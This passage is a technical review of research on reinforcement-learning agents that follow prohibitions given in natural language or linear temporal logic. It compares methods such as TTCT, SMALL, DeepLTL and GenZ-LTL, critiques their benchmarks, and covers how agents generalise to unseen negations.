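Lou and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether the agent had violated the constraint. GPT-3.5 did worst on reward, violations and prediction accuracy. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and the policy trained on its answers gradually learned the task but still did worse than the one trained with the embedding method. Both models are several generations old, so the ranking may well have changed. The comparison is worth repeating because a model that answers directly needs no fine-tuning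 on constraints, so it should not do better on familiar constraints than on new ones.

To test how much pretraining contributed, Lou and colleagues replaced the sentence encoder with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that POLCO used. Cost prediction became very poor, and training on the predicted costs collapsed. However, the comparison put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Its only training was ten rounds on pairs of constraints, so it had never learned to encode descriptions of the agent's behaviour, which the cost predictor compares with the constraints. The pretrained encoder could already compare sentences in general. An LSTM trained on labelled pairs of constraints and descriptions would have been a closer match for POLCO's interpreter.

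When the agent trained on the true costs instead, the version with the LSTM performed very well. The policy only had to tell 20 condensed sentences apart and learn what each one prohibited, much as it could with 20 coloured flags. An encoder with almost no knowledge of English was enough. An agent can therefore do well on this benchmark without being able to understand unfamiliar sentences.

### What the policy receives at test time

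This system uses the text of a constraint in two ways. During training, the cost predictor compares it with descriptions of the agent's behaviour to assign penalties. The policy network also receives the text's embedding, h_c, as an input, so that it can behave differently under different bans. After training, only the policy uses the text. If a user then types a new sentence, the cost predictor's recall no longer matters, and whether the agent obeys the sentence depends on how the policy responds to an embedding it has never received.

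There is some reason to expect the policy to respect new paraphrases of a constraint. Fine-tuning gathers constraints with the same meaning into a cluster, so on the grid the 20 embeddings should form about three clusters, one for each hazard. A good paraphrase of the lava ban should land in or near the lava cluster, and the policy would probably treat it as a lava ban. The results on synonyms for goals also support this expectation. But Lou and colleagues don't report testing new paraphrases. The main text of their paper describes no constraint kept out of training, and the baselines and ablations all use the same 20 texts per task.

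The older work was stricter in this respect, because Yang and colleagues set aside 197 sentences for evaluation, even though their language encoder was much weaker. A similar test of the newer system would take little work. Researchers could train it on 15 of the 20 constraints, making sure each hazard still appears in training, and compare violations under the remaining five with violations under the 15 it trained on.

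A designer could instead let the agent practise under the new sentence, with the cost predictor supplying the penalties. This would no longer be zero-shot, but nobody would have to write a new cost function. The penalties would, however, depend on the similarity threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the description "The agent stepped on lava" has a similarity of 0.62 to a familiar lava ban and 0.37 to an unusual paraphrase, while the corresponding scores for water are 0.15 and 0.10. An agent that had to pick the most relevant hazard would choose lava both times. With a threshold of 0.4, though, the paraphrase would trigger no penalty, and the agent would train as though lava were allowed. This kind of cost predictor therefore can't tolerate a general drop in similarity the way an agent that follows goals can. The two tasks also needed different thresholds, which suggests that the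 same score can mean different things in different tasks.

### Matching whole trajectories

Lou and colleagues' predictor evaluates one description at a time, so it cannot represent a ban like "no water once you have touched lava". Dong and colleagues designed TTCT to evaluate the whole trajectory against the text.

An agent first explores with a random policy. A program then analyses the trajectories and uses templates to write constraints that the agent violated. Each training example pairs one of these constraints with a trajectory that ends at the moment of violation. A transformer encodes the trajectory step by step, using only the current and earlier steps, while BERT encodes the constraint.

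Training combines three losses. One matches trajectories to sentences, as explained earlier. Its target includes every matching sentence, because a trajectory can match several. For example, an agent that walks through water and then onto lava violates both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava". Another loss compares steps within one trajectory. It raises the sentence's similarity to the trajectory at the final step and lowers it at earlier steps, when the agent had not yet broken the rule.

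The third loss trains a cost-assignment layer, which produces the earlier feedback described in the previous section. For a trajectory τ_t up to step t and a constraint y, the predicted cost is

ĉ_t = 1 if sim(τ_t, y) ≥ β, and otherwise a value between 0 and 1 from the cost-assignment layer

Here sim is a scaled cosine similarity and β is a threshold. For example, given the constraint "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the layer assigned relatively high costs to the steps onto lava that activated the ban.

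Dong and colleagues tested the method with several learning algorithms. In their version of the HazardWorld grid, an episode ends at the first violation, so the average cost is the share of episodes in which the agent broke its constraint. The results below are for PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the same kind of adjustable penalty that Lou and colleagues used.

| Source of costs during training | Share of episodes with a violation | Reward |
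|---|---|---|
| True cost function | 0.61 | 2.71 |
| TTCT without assigned step costs | 0.56 | 2.57 |
| Full TTCT | 0.28 | 2.70 |
| None (constraints ignored) | 0.88 | 2.55 |

The full method cut violations by more than half compared with the true cost function, at practically the same reward. Most of that advantage disappeared without the assigned step costs, which give the agent feedback earlier. The language component alone was about as useful as the true cost function, which is a good result for a learned replacement. The pattern was less clear with other algorithms. With FOCOPS, removing the step costs slightly reduced violations, from 0.48 to 0.43, but cut the reward roughly in half. Even with the full method, the PPO-Lagrangian agent broke its constraint in more than a quarter of episodes.

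TTCT detected violations with an AUC of 0.98, which means that a trajectory and a constraint it violates would receive a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair about 98% of the time. At the threshold that Dong and colleagues chose from the same analysis, recall was about 98% and precision about 81%, so almost one alarm in five was false. Their accuracy of 98% is less informative because, together with the other figures, it implies that only about 6% to 10% of the pairs were violations. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore have been right at least 90% of the time.

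### The split and the zero-shot test

None of these figures measures performance on new sentences. Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 constraints and randomly assigned 80% of the trajectory–sentence pairs to training and 20% to testing. The same sentence can appear in many pairs. If it appears in ten, the chance that all ten end up in the test set is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Nearly every test sentence must therefore also have appeared in the training set, paired with a different trajectory. The same trajectory can also appear in both sets with different sentences. Dong and colleagues say they used a batch of pairs for the violation analysis, but not whether it came from the training set or the test set.

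The sentences also came from templates, and TTCT's training adjusts BERT on them. Hill and colleagues froze BERT to avoid this. A very low learning rate gave TTCT some protection, but its designers report no test on sentences written by people outside the project. Starting from a pretrained model doesn't guarantee that its wider vocabulary still works after training. Replacing the template sentences with human paraphrases and measuring precision and recall again would test this.

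Dong and colleagues do report a zero-shot test. They used the TTCT model trained on HazardWorld, without further training, to supply costs in another grid environment called LavaWall. Each LavaWall map has a wall of lava with a single gap, and the agent must reach the reward on the other side without stepping on the lava. Agents trained with TTCT's predicted costs had a low violation rate, comparable to that of agents trained with the true costs.

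This shows that the cost predictor can work on a new layout. The policy trained in LavaWall, so "zero-shot" applies only to the predictor. Dong and colleagues describe LavaWall as having different hazardous materials from HazardWorld, but the hazard they specify is lava, which was already one of HazardWorld's three. They also don't describe any new wording for the constraint. The result may encourage a designer who wants to reuse a lava ban on another map, but it provides no evidence about unseen prohibitions.

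### Teams of agents and a single ban

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended the embedding method to teams. Their system, SMALL, condenses and encodes a constraint much as Lou and colleagues' system does, but it doesn't rely on similarity alone. It also asks a second language model whether the agent has violated the constraint. The predicted cost for agent i at step t is

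ĉ = v × max(0, similarity)

where v is 1 if the model's answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

The second model corrects a weakness of the similarity score. A description of an agent walking safely past a hazard resembles a ban on touching it, so the score can indicate that a situation is relevant to the constraint, but not whether the agent has violated it. When Wang and colleagues removed v in a task with two four-legged robots, the average cost fell slightly, from 5.8 to 4.8, but the reward fell from 11.6 to 5.1. They attribute this to excessive caution.

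In another ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding of the constraint with a random vector. The average cost rose from 5.8 to 34.5. An ordinary multi-agent algorithm that received the real embedding but no costs averaged 22.4. They conclude that SMALL's advantage comes from understanding language. The experiment does show that the system needs a meaningful embedding, but much of the increase has a simpler explanation. A random vector has a similarity of around zero to almost any description, so the predicted costs would be close to zero and the robots would train almost as if there were no constraint. A better control would give the robots the embedding of a different prohibition and check whether they obeyed that one instead.

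In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues list 83 constraint texts for the grid environment. All of them prohibit water, allow lava and grass, and warn against collisions with other robots. Most are close variations on one sentence, and one text appears three times word for word. A pretrained model should be most useful for indirect phrasing, such as the text that begins "You have a pair of magic shoes to walk on lava and meadow" and goes on to warn that the agent cannot swim. But if the agents trained only on these 83 texts, a policy could satisfy every one of them by always avoiding water and other robots, without processing the text.

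The same is true of the robot navigation tasks in the preprint, where the cost was the number of contacts with blue hazards however the constraint was worded, so the robots did not need to tell one text from another. A low cost in these tasks shows that SMALL can turn a sentence into a useful training signal, but not that the trained policy responds to the sentence.

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim that SMALL can understand descriptions it has "never encountered before". They seem to base this on having fine-tuned the encoder on a separate set of texts from the one used to train the policies. Without fine-tuning, the average cost was 10.5 instead of 5.8, so fine-tuning apparently helped with sentences outside its own data. However, the two sets may have overlapped, because both blue-circle sentences in their example of fine-tuning data also appear in the list of constraints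 for robot navigation. In any case, the policies were evaluated on the same texts they were trained on. The published version does not repeat the claim in its account of the main results.

The ablations also don't show how strong a language model the method needs, because it is unclear which model produced them. The preprint gives Llama3-8B as an example of the model that answers yes or no, while the 2026 version names Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth of the size. Yet the ablation figures in the two versions are identical after rounding.

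The 2026 version adds a driving environment with more varied prohibitions, based on four rules from the UK Highway Code. Five cars controlled by the learning system share a road with five others. Under all four rules, SMALL committed markedly fewer violations than the same algorithms without predicted costs, but in some cases it earned 10% to 15% less reward. Because the rules differ in meaning, this environment would be better for testing generalisation, first to new phrasings of each rule and then to a rule left out of training. Wang and colleagues report results for each rule but describe neither test.

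Traffic rules also show a limit of comparing embeddings. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with examples such as "keep left unless overtaking", where "unless" determines when the rule applies. A similarity score reduces the whole sentence to a single number, without representing the exception separately. SMALL relies on the model that answers yes or no to handle the exception, whereas a translation into formal logic would state it explicitly.

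## The case for formal logic, and the test of new combinations

The rule "keep left unless overtaking" can be written as the formula G (left ∨ overtaking), which means that at every step the car is on the left or overtaking. The formula makes the exception explicit, and a short program can check any recorded drive against it. Advocates of formal logic argue that agents will handle new combinations of constraints reliably only if the constraints have explicit structure like this.

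The number of possible combinations of bans grows quickly. Four hazards allow 15 different sets of simultaneous bans, and a task with two stages, each with its own bans or none, allows 256 arrangements. No training set can cover all the arrangements for longer tasks. In a formal language, the meaning of a new formula follows from its parts by fixed rules, so a program can work out which behaviour violates it without new labels. A policy trained on some formulas is less certain to behave correctly under others.

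### Three formulas

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given step, such as "the agent is on lava". A labelling function takes the current state and returns the propositions that are true in it. The formulas in this section combine propositions using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until).

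| Formula | English equivalent |
|---|---|
| G ¬lava | "Never step on lava" |
| ¬lava U key | "Get the key, and stay off lava until you have it" |
| G (lava → G ¬water) | "No water once you have touched lava" |

The second formula includes a goal, because "until" in LTL requires the event after it to happen. Agents that follow LTL usually receive the task and its prohibitions together in one formula, such as F key ∧ G ¬lava. Their only reward is for satisfying the formula. Their results are therefore about prohibitions within a stated task, a narrower setting than HazardWorld.

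### From a formula to a list of steps

Standard algorithms convert an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, which tracks progress using a set of states and rules for moving between them. For example, the formula ¬lava U (key ∧ (¬water U ball)) means "Stay off lava until you have the key, then stay off water until you have the ball". On a map with one key and one ball, its automaton works as follows.

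| Automaton state | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | key | lava |
| Key collected | ball | water |
| Ball collected | nothing more | nothing more |

If the agent steps on lava in the first state, or on water in the second, the automaton moves to a failure state it cannot leave. Every path to success is therefore a sequence of steps, in each of which the agent must reach one thing while avoiding another.

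The automaton also supplies memory. For "no water once you have touched lava", it starts in a state that prohibits nothing, and a step onto lava moves it to a state that prohibits water. POLCO needed an extra recurrent network to learn to track past events, whereas the automaton tracks them exactly for any formula if the labels are correct.

### What the agents trained on

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy on whole formulas. Each episode begins with a formula drawn at random from a large set. After every step, a procedure called progression reduces the formula to its unfinished part. In the example above, collecting the key leaves ¬water U ball. A graph neural network encodes the remaining formula for the policy, which receives a reward of 1 for satisfying it and −1 for making it impossible to satisfy.

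The sets of possible tasks contained up to about 10^39 formulas. A formula drawn at random from such a set is almost certainly new to the agent, but it has the same general form as those in training. Testing on these formulas resembles the random split of sentences in HazardWorld. A harder test would use formulas of a different length or shape.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains an agent on random sequences of reach-avoid steps, without using any formulas. Training starts with single goals and moves on to longer sequences with things to avoid. When the trained agent receives a new formula, a program builds an automaton from it and lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula. The agent then follows the sequence it expects to complete most successfully.

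A formula may therefore be "unseen" even though the agent practised the sequence extracted from it many times. *One Subgoal at a Time* points out that the sequences underlying some of DeepLTL's own test formulas had probably occurred in training.

GenZ-LTL, the agent in *One Subgoal at a Time*, trains on single steps, each with one thing to reach and a possibly empty set of things to avoid. At test time the policy receives only the current step from the automaton, so a longer formula doesn't give it a new kind of input.

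GenZ-LTL also treats the "avoid" part as a hard constraint. Let h be a function that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. For a state s and a step σ, training aims to

maximise V_r(s, σ) subject to V_h(s, σ) ≤ 0, where V_h(s, σ) = max_t h(s_t)

Here V_r is the expected reward for reaching the target, and V_h is the worst violation on the path ahead. Unlike the average limit in a CMDP, this constraint does not let safe steps offset a forbidden one, because a single forbidden step makes the maximum positive. The constraint applies only where a safe path exists, and elsewhere the aim is to minimise the violation. In practice, training approximates this with a penalty whose weight depends on the state.

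GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's input. In the test environment ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among coloured regions and has a separate set of lidar distances for each colour. GenZ-LTL gives the policy the distances to the target colour and merges the distances to all forbidden colours into one set by taking the smallest in each direction. If lava is 4 metres ahead and water is 2 metres ahead, and the step prohibits both, the policy receives a single "avoid" reading of 2 metres, which doesn't identify the hazard.

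GenZ-LTL's results are therefore weak evidence about new sets of simultaneous bans. Training draws from the set of possible steps, which already includes some with several things to avoid, and the merging makes two bans look much like one larger ban. The formulas instead test whether familiar steps still work when a new formula chains them together.

### Success on unseen formulas

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on complex formulas, including conditions nested inside other conditions. It satisfied each formula in 97% to 100% of episodes in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with letters to reach or avoid, and in 90% to 98% in ZoneEnv. LTL2Action's success rates were 41% to 79% in LetterWorld and 14% to 93% in ZoneEnv. But DeepLTL reached only 81% to 91% when the GenZ-LTL paper reused four of the LetterWorld formulas, so success rates from different papers are not interchangeable.

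*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents directly, on formulas from the training distribution ("familiar") and from outside it ("unseen"). The table gives percentages of episodes. Episodes that neither satisfied nor violated the formula ran out of time.

| Agent and environment | Success, familiar | Success, unseen | Violation, familiar | Violation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
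| LTL2Action, LetterWorld | 59 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| DeepLTL, LetterWorld | 83 | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| GenZ-LTL, LetterWorld | 98 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| LTL2Action, ZoneEnv | 58 | 4 | 21 | 40 |
| DeepLTL, ZoneEnv | 84 | 71 | 9 | 13 |
| GenZ-LTL, ZoneEnv | 98 | 96 | 1 | 1 |

LTL2Action's failure is the most informative result about explicit structure. Its policy receives the complete structure of every formula but satisfies almost no formulas of an unfamiliar kind, so giving a network well-structured input evidently isn't enough. The agents that did better used a program to break the formula into pieces, so their policies only had to carry out pieces like those from training.

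Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to unfamiliar automata and longer sequences. For DeepLTL, length alone could account for nearly all of the decline. Its successful episodes took about twice as many steps on the unseen formulas (14.3 against 7.3 in LetterWorld). If an agent completes a task 83% of the time, it should complete two such tasks in a row about 0.83², or 69%, of the time. DeepLTL succeeded 70% of the time. In ZoneEnv, the estimate and the actual success rate were both 71%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that failures are independent, but it suggests that novelty caused little of the decline.

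The estimate is far too high for LTL2Action, which reached 1% in LetterWorld instead of the estimated 35% or so. It is also too high for RAD-embeddings, another agent in the comparison, which encodes the whole automaton for its policy. Its success in ZoneEnv fell from 92% to 69%, compared with an estimate of about 85% based on doubled length. So unfamiliar structure itself appears to reduce the success of the agents that encode a whole formula or automaton.

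Standing prohibitions such as G ¬magenta are harder, because the agent has to respect them for as long as it runs. *One Subgoal at a Time* tested this with episodes ten times as long as in training. One formula required the agent to keep visiting blue and green while never entering yellow or magenta. DeepLTL broke the ban in 39% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 7%. DeepLTL acts on a prohibition in its chosen sequence only if breaking it would reduce the agent's expected success by more than a set threshold, and Guo and colleagues note that a suitable threshold may vary from one formula to another.

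In *SpecRLBench*, the closest test to "stay off both lava and water" increased the number of things the agent had to avoid at once. Violations rose substantially for every agent except GenZ-LTL. GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate, but its success rate also fell. More bans leave fewer routes, so success should fall somewhat even for an agent that understands every formula.

These comparisons show that some ways of using logic work much better than others. They can't show that logic handles new combinations better than language does, because all the agents received logic and none read English constraints.

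### The cost of taking one step at a time

*SpecRLBench* comes from the group that designed GenZ-LTL, so a competing group's check of the result is useful. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, reimplemented six agents in one framework and trained each ten times. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99% to 100% of episodes in LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a simulated robot arm environment. Without the merged readings, a hand-designed simplification, it still reached 93% in LetterWorld and 96% in ZoneEnv, but only 45% with the arm. The simplification could not be used in a warehouse environment.

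GenZ-LTL has another weakness, which its designers acknowledge. It is myopic, meaning that it plans only for the current step. For example, the prohibition might be "no water once you have touched lava", on a map where the agent can reach the key over lava but can then reach the ball only through water. Crossing lava is allowed while the agent goes for the key, so it may take that route and then be unable to reach the ball without a violation. This can happen even though the prohibition is unambiguous, because the agent doesn't consider it before it applies.

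Jackermeier and colleagues tested this kind of foresight in a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple region removes every green one. An agent that needs green later should stay out of purple, although the formula contains no such rule. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 70% of episodes, DeepLTL in 84% and StructLTL, a 2026 successor to DeepLTL, in 93%. SemLTL, another 2026 agent, reached only 68%. Its policy takes the whole task into account, but it had apparently not learned to use that information during training.

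The difference is larger for some individual formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), which introduced StructLTL, includes the task "reach purple and reach green, in either order". GenZ-LTL completed it in 51% of episodes, about what an agent would achieve by choosing the order at random, while StructLTL completed it in 95%. A longer formula required the agent to reach purple and, separately, to reach red, then yellow, then green with no red in between. The success rates were 13% for GenZ-LTL, 47% for DeepLTL and 81% for StructLTL.

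An agent trained on single steps can therefore handle unfamiliar sequences, but it does poorly when the steps interfere with one another. This weakness could matter a great deal for a household robot, because a permitted action often determines which later actions are safe.

### Translating English into logic

People write prohibitions in English, so an LTL agent also needs a translator. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) describes Lang2LTL, which converts commands such as "always avoid the First Street under construction" into LTL formulas. It can work in a new place without retraining if it has a semantic map, which records what is where. A physical robot using it followed 52 different commands in two indoor environments.

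The evaluation data for Lang2LTL contained 2,125 formulas with different meanings, built from 47 templates, or about 45 per template. A new formula may therefore put a new street into a familiar template ("never enter X"), or it may have a structure that no training example had. The second kind is the test of new combinations, and success with the first is little evidence of success with the second.

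*Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) reports 75% accuracy after fine-tuning a language model with at most 12 human annotations, which the method expands into a larger training set. That is impressive for so little human effort, and later language models may well do better. But the 75% is accuracy on known formula structures, because the method assumes that the designer knows every possible structure in advance. The paper leaves unseen structures to future work.

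A weak translator limits the whole system. If it translates 75% of requests correctly, and the agent then satisfies 95% of those formulas, about 71% of requests end as the user intended, plus any where a wrong formula happens to produce the right behaviour.

Some translation errors are hard to notice. Suppose a user types "Stay off lava and water" and the translator returns G ¬(lava ∧ water) instead of the correct G ¬(lava ∨ water). The returned formula bans only tiles that are both lava and water. No such tile exists, so the agent may take the short route across three lava tiles, and a program that checks the formula will find no violation.

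"Until" can cause the opposite problem. A translator might turn "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" into ¬lava U water. The user only wanted to rule out lava before water, and would have accepted an agent that visited neither. But the formula requires the agent to visit water at some point, even if it could reach the key without doing so. The correct formula, (¬lava U water) ∨ G ¬lava, allows the agent to avoid both.

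The success rates in the previous sections would not reveal either mistake, because they measure how often the agent obeys the formula. To find such errors, a test has to compare the agent's behaviour with what the person meant, which is sometimes unclear. The translator with 75% accuracy maps each command to one formula, although its designers acknowledge that many commands are ambiguous. A system can instead ask the user what they meant, as the navigation system of Feng and colleagues sometimes did.

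A system can also enforce a formula without training a policy on it. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), GPT-4 proposes a robot's actions one at a time, while a separate monitor tracks the robot's state and removes unsafe actions. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends GPT-4 an error message, and GPT-4 proposes another. An alternative version puts the constraints in GPT-4's prompt, so the language model does all the reasoning about them. The monitor can enforce a new combination of constraints immediately, since it needs only the new formula. If that formula is wrong, the monitor will immediately start to block safe actions or allow dangerous ones, and will do so consistently.

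### Adding masks instead

POLCO combines prohibitions without logic or translation. Yang and colleagues add together the masks for several constraints, with no retraining. Addition is simple enough that we can work out which combinations it can represent, assuming each mask is correct.

Adding masks works for two plain prohibitions. The sum of the masks for "never lava" and "never water" marks both surfaces, which correctly leaves only the long route over grass. A correct mask still doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the policy has to handle more forbidden cells than it met under a single ban. There is also a minor technical problem when two constraints forbid the same cell. Unless the sum is capped at 1, that cell gets the value 2, which never occurred in training.

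Adding masks can't express exceptions. For "no water, unless you are carrying the key", the water cells should become available once the agent has the key, but another mask can only forbid more cells. The formula G (water → carrying key) expresses the exception directly.

For the rule "you may cross lava or water, but not both", adding the masks for the two plain bans is too strict, because it forbids both surfaces from the start. But a user could split the rule into two sentences, "no water after lava" and "no lava after water". The interpreter for sequential constraints has memory, so the summed mask would start empty and, once the agent had crossed one surface, forbid the other. Addition works here only because a person has already worked out the rule's logical structure. In LTL, the original rule is ¬(F lava ∧ F water), and converting it to an automaton produces the two cases automatically.

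Budgets cause a different problem, because the limit is not part of the mask. Suppose one sentence allows two steps on lava and another allows one step on water. If a designer adds the masks and the limits, the agent gets a shared budget of three steps across lava and water. It can then cross three lava tiles, although the user allowed only two. A union of cells with one limit can represent a shared budget if someone supplies the right total, but it can't represent separate budgets.

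A test that combines only plain prohibitions therefore can't show whether an agent handles combinations in general, because it covers the one case where adding masks is certain to give the correct set of forbidden cells. Tests of exceptions, alternatives and separate budgets would be much more informative, and most of them could be built from HazardWorld's texts.

Both approaches combine prohibitions by taking the union of the forbidden regions. POLCO does this by adding masks, and GenZ-LTL does it by keeping the smallest distance when it merges lidar readings. The important difference is that GenZ-LTL has an automaton that recalculates the union whenever an event changes what is forbidden. In principle, an automaton could also supply the masks for a POLCO-style policy, which would let it handle exceptions and alternatives without changing the policy network.

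### A fixed list of events

The most serious objection to logic is that someone has to decide in advance what its formulas can mention. Vaezipoor and colleagues first fix a vocabulary of events that the agent can detect, such as opening a window or turning on a stove. A user can combine these events in endless ways, but if the vocabulary has no proposition for ice, no formula can ban it. Any attempt to translate "keep off the ice" into such a vocabulary will either fail or ban something else.

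Advocates of formal logic can reply that every agent needs some way to recognise a hazard, and that POLCO and the system of Lou and colleagues also covered only hazards that a programmer had anticipated. Logic makes the list of hazards visible, so a designer can see what is missing and improve one detector without retraining everything else. This is a fair defence against the charge that logic is uniquely limited, but logic still covers only the hazards that someone anticipated.

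Longer lists also make learning harder. Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in the robot arm environment with more and more propositions while keeping the test tasks the same. Every agent got worse except GenZ-LTL with merged readings. StructLTL did well with up to nine propositions but deteriorated sharply beyond that, and a home contains far more than nine things that a person might want a robot to avoid. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to how hard it is to connect each proposition with the right part of the agent's observations.

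*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the fixed list of propositions by using predicates, which are propositions with adjustable values. A single predicate such as "the cube is at position x" replaces a separate proposition for each forbidden location, and a small network converts x into an input for the policy. The agent can then respect a ban on carrying the cube to a position that never appeared in training. Together with extra rewards for getting closer to a goal, this raised near-zero success rates to between 75% and 97% in the paper's hardest environment. The set of predicates is still fixed, and each one needs its own labelling function, so a new kind of hazard is harder to add than a new forbidden position.

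GenZ-LTL may adapt more easily to new hazards, because its policy receives only "reach" and "avoid" readings. If a designer built an ice detector that reported distances in the same format as the others, its output could feed into the "avoid" reading, and the policy might not need retraining. The detector would also have to be reliable. According to Jackermeier and colleagues, all six agents they compared assume accurate labels, computed from information about the simulator's state that a real robot would not have. Guo and colleagues list adaptation to unseen propositions among the field's underexplored problems.

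## Does an agent understand an unseen "not"?

In a logical formula, the symbol ¬ has the same effect on every proposition, so a program that can check "lava" can also check "not lava". A network that reads English has to learn the effect of "not" from examples, which cover only some of the words it might be given. Suppose an agent has learned "find an X" for many objects and "find something that is not an X" for some of them. If it understands "not", it should be able to follow the negated instruction for the other objects.

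In this test, the agent's goal is to find "something that is not a box", and it succeeds as soon as it finds any other object. A standing prohibition such as "never touch a box" is different because the agent must respect it at every step while pursuing something else. Most experiments on unseen negation concern goals, so they are only indirect evidence about prohibitions.

### Why "not" is harder than a new noun

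A noun usually names one kind of thing. If an agent has learned to find a helicopter and to lift a pencil, then "lift a helicopter" only joins a familiar action to a familiar object. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, found that an agent in a simulated 3D room did this almost perfectly for objects it had never lifted in training. (Felix Hill also led the synonym tests described earlier.)

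"Not a pencil", by contrast, covers 99 objects in a world of 100, and they have nothing in common except that they are not pencils. An agent could behave correctly in training by working out which object the noun names and going to another one. It could also treat "not a pencil" as one long word and memorise which objects earn a reward when that word appears. The memorised list is useless for "not a teddy" if that phrase never came up in training.

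Memorising is easy when there are few words. If both objects in each room come from the same six, the agent has to remember 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of phrase and acceptable object. With 100 words there are 9,900 combinations, and the general rule is much simpler than the full list. An agent's understanding of "not" might therefore depend on how many words it has practised negating.

### Negating six words or a hundred

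Hill and colleagues tested whether an agent could apply "not" to new objects in rooms that each held two objects. Under "find a box", the agent earned a reward for approaching the box and continuing to look at it. Under "find something that is not a box", it had to do the same with the other object. It learned the plain instruction for every object but the negated instruction for only 6, 40 or 100 of them. The test used eight other objects, including a teddy, a cushion and a racket, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The agent already knew the names of these objects, so only their combination with "not" was new.

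| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six words, the agent did worse than chance. Told to find something that was not a teddy, it was more likely to find the teddy. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had memorised sets of acceptable objects. It had no set for "not a teddy", and the familiar noun probably drew it to the teddy. An agent that failed this way on a prohibition would seek out the thing it was told to avoid.

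The 78% accuracy is encouraging, but it may include some correct guesses. If the agent understood a share p of the instructions and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be p + (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 56%. The largest training set also contained a pillow and toilet tissue, which are similar to the cushion and toilet roll in the test, so this similarity may account for some of the improvement. Hill and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between training runs.

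### The visual network and early stopping

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether six words could be enough with a different visual network. Their instructions, written in a simple temporal logic, included tasks such as "get something different from iron". They used two grid worlds. In one, inspired by Minecraft, the instruction contained a picture of the object, and the test objects were completely new. In the other, MiniGrid, the instruction was text, and the agents had learned the objects' names from plain instructions.

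León and colleagues were concerned that an agent could earn a good reward just by reaching objects quickly, so they used the same-scene control described earlier. They built test maps with two objects, one that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. A reliable instruction directed the agent to the rewarding object, and a deceptive one directed it to the penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should earn a lot with the reliable instruction and little with the deceptive one, while an agent that ignores them should earn about the same with both.

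The table shows the average reward for negated instructions about unseen objects, with the reliable instruction first and the deceptive one second. A random walker scores 1.

| Visual network | Minecraft-style, 6 training objects | Minecraft-style, 20 | MiniGrid, 6 | MiniGrid, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-CNN | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.94 / 3.97 | 2.83 / 0.44 | 2.77 / 0.34 |
| ResNet | 3.52 / 3.49 | 3.09 / 1.26 | 3.02 / 2.97 | 5.05 / 0.20 |
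| Network matched to the grid | 2.20 / 0.44 | 4.40 / 0.14 | 2.01 / 0.41 | 5.03 / 0.16 |

The first two are common general-purpose designs. León and colleagues built the third so that its output has one cell per map tile. It was the only one that followed unseen negations in all four settings, even with six training objects. With so few objects, the results varied considerably, and the 2.20 has a standard deviation of 1.30 over five training runs.

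León and colleagues don't claim to know why the match matters. One plausible reason is that an agent with a separate cell for each tile can compare each object directly with the one in the instruction. If the cells blend neighbouring tiles, the comparison is harder and memorising is relatively easier.

The Atari-CNN agent's score in the Minecraft-style world is misleading. After training on six objects, it scored 2.87 on ordinary test maps with unseen objects, compared with 1.80 for the matched network, but it apparently ignored the instructions altogether.

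The length of training also mattered. León and colleagues used six further objects as a validation set and kept the version of each agent that did best on them. When they instead trained the ResNet agent on 20 objects until its learning levelled off, its reward for negated instructions changed from 3.09 / 1.26 to 1.18 / 1.61, so it now did better when the instruction was deceptive than when it was not. Its results on plain instructions hardly changed. They conclude that long training leads the agent to treat "not copper" as a single word meaning every training object except copper, much as Hill and colleagues had suspected.

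León and colleagues think this also explains why the earlier agent did poorly with 40 words. That may be right, but they tested it in their own grid world, not in the 3D room. The validation set also weakens the claim that six objects are enough, since deciding when to stop training required instructions for six more.

### Avoiding what the agent once had to reach

A later experiment comes much closer to a standing prohibition. *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) trained agents on tasks such as "avoid orange lava until reaching a gray or dark-green key". The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step that broke the condition and −0.05 for any other step. In the MiniGrid version, if a test instruction banned orange lava, the words "orange" and "lava" had appeared in training only in instructions to reach orange lava.

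The researchers proposed a network with two streams. One processes the agent's observation without access to the instruction, so it can't learn that particular objects are good or bad. The other combines the observation with the instruction and passes on only a short summary of the current goal. On the largest maps, the best two-stream agent scored 22% higher than the best standard agent in MiniGrid and 33% higher in the Minecraft-style world. The advantage shrank with longer summaries, apparently because they also carried information specific to the training objects.

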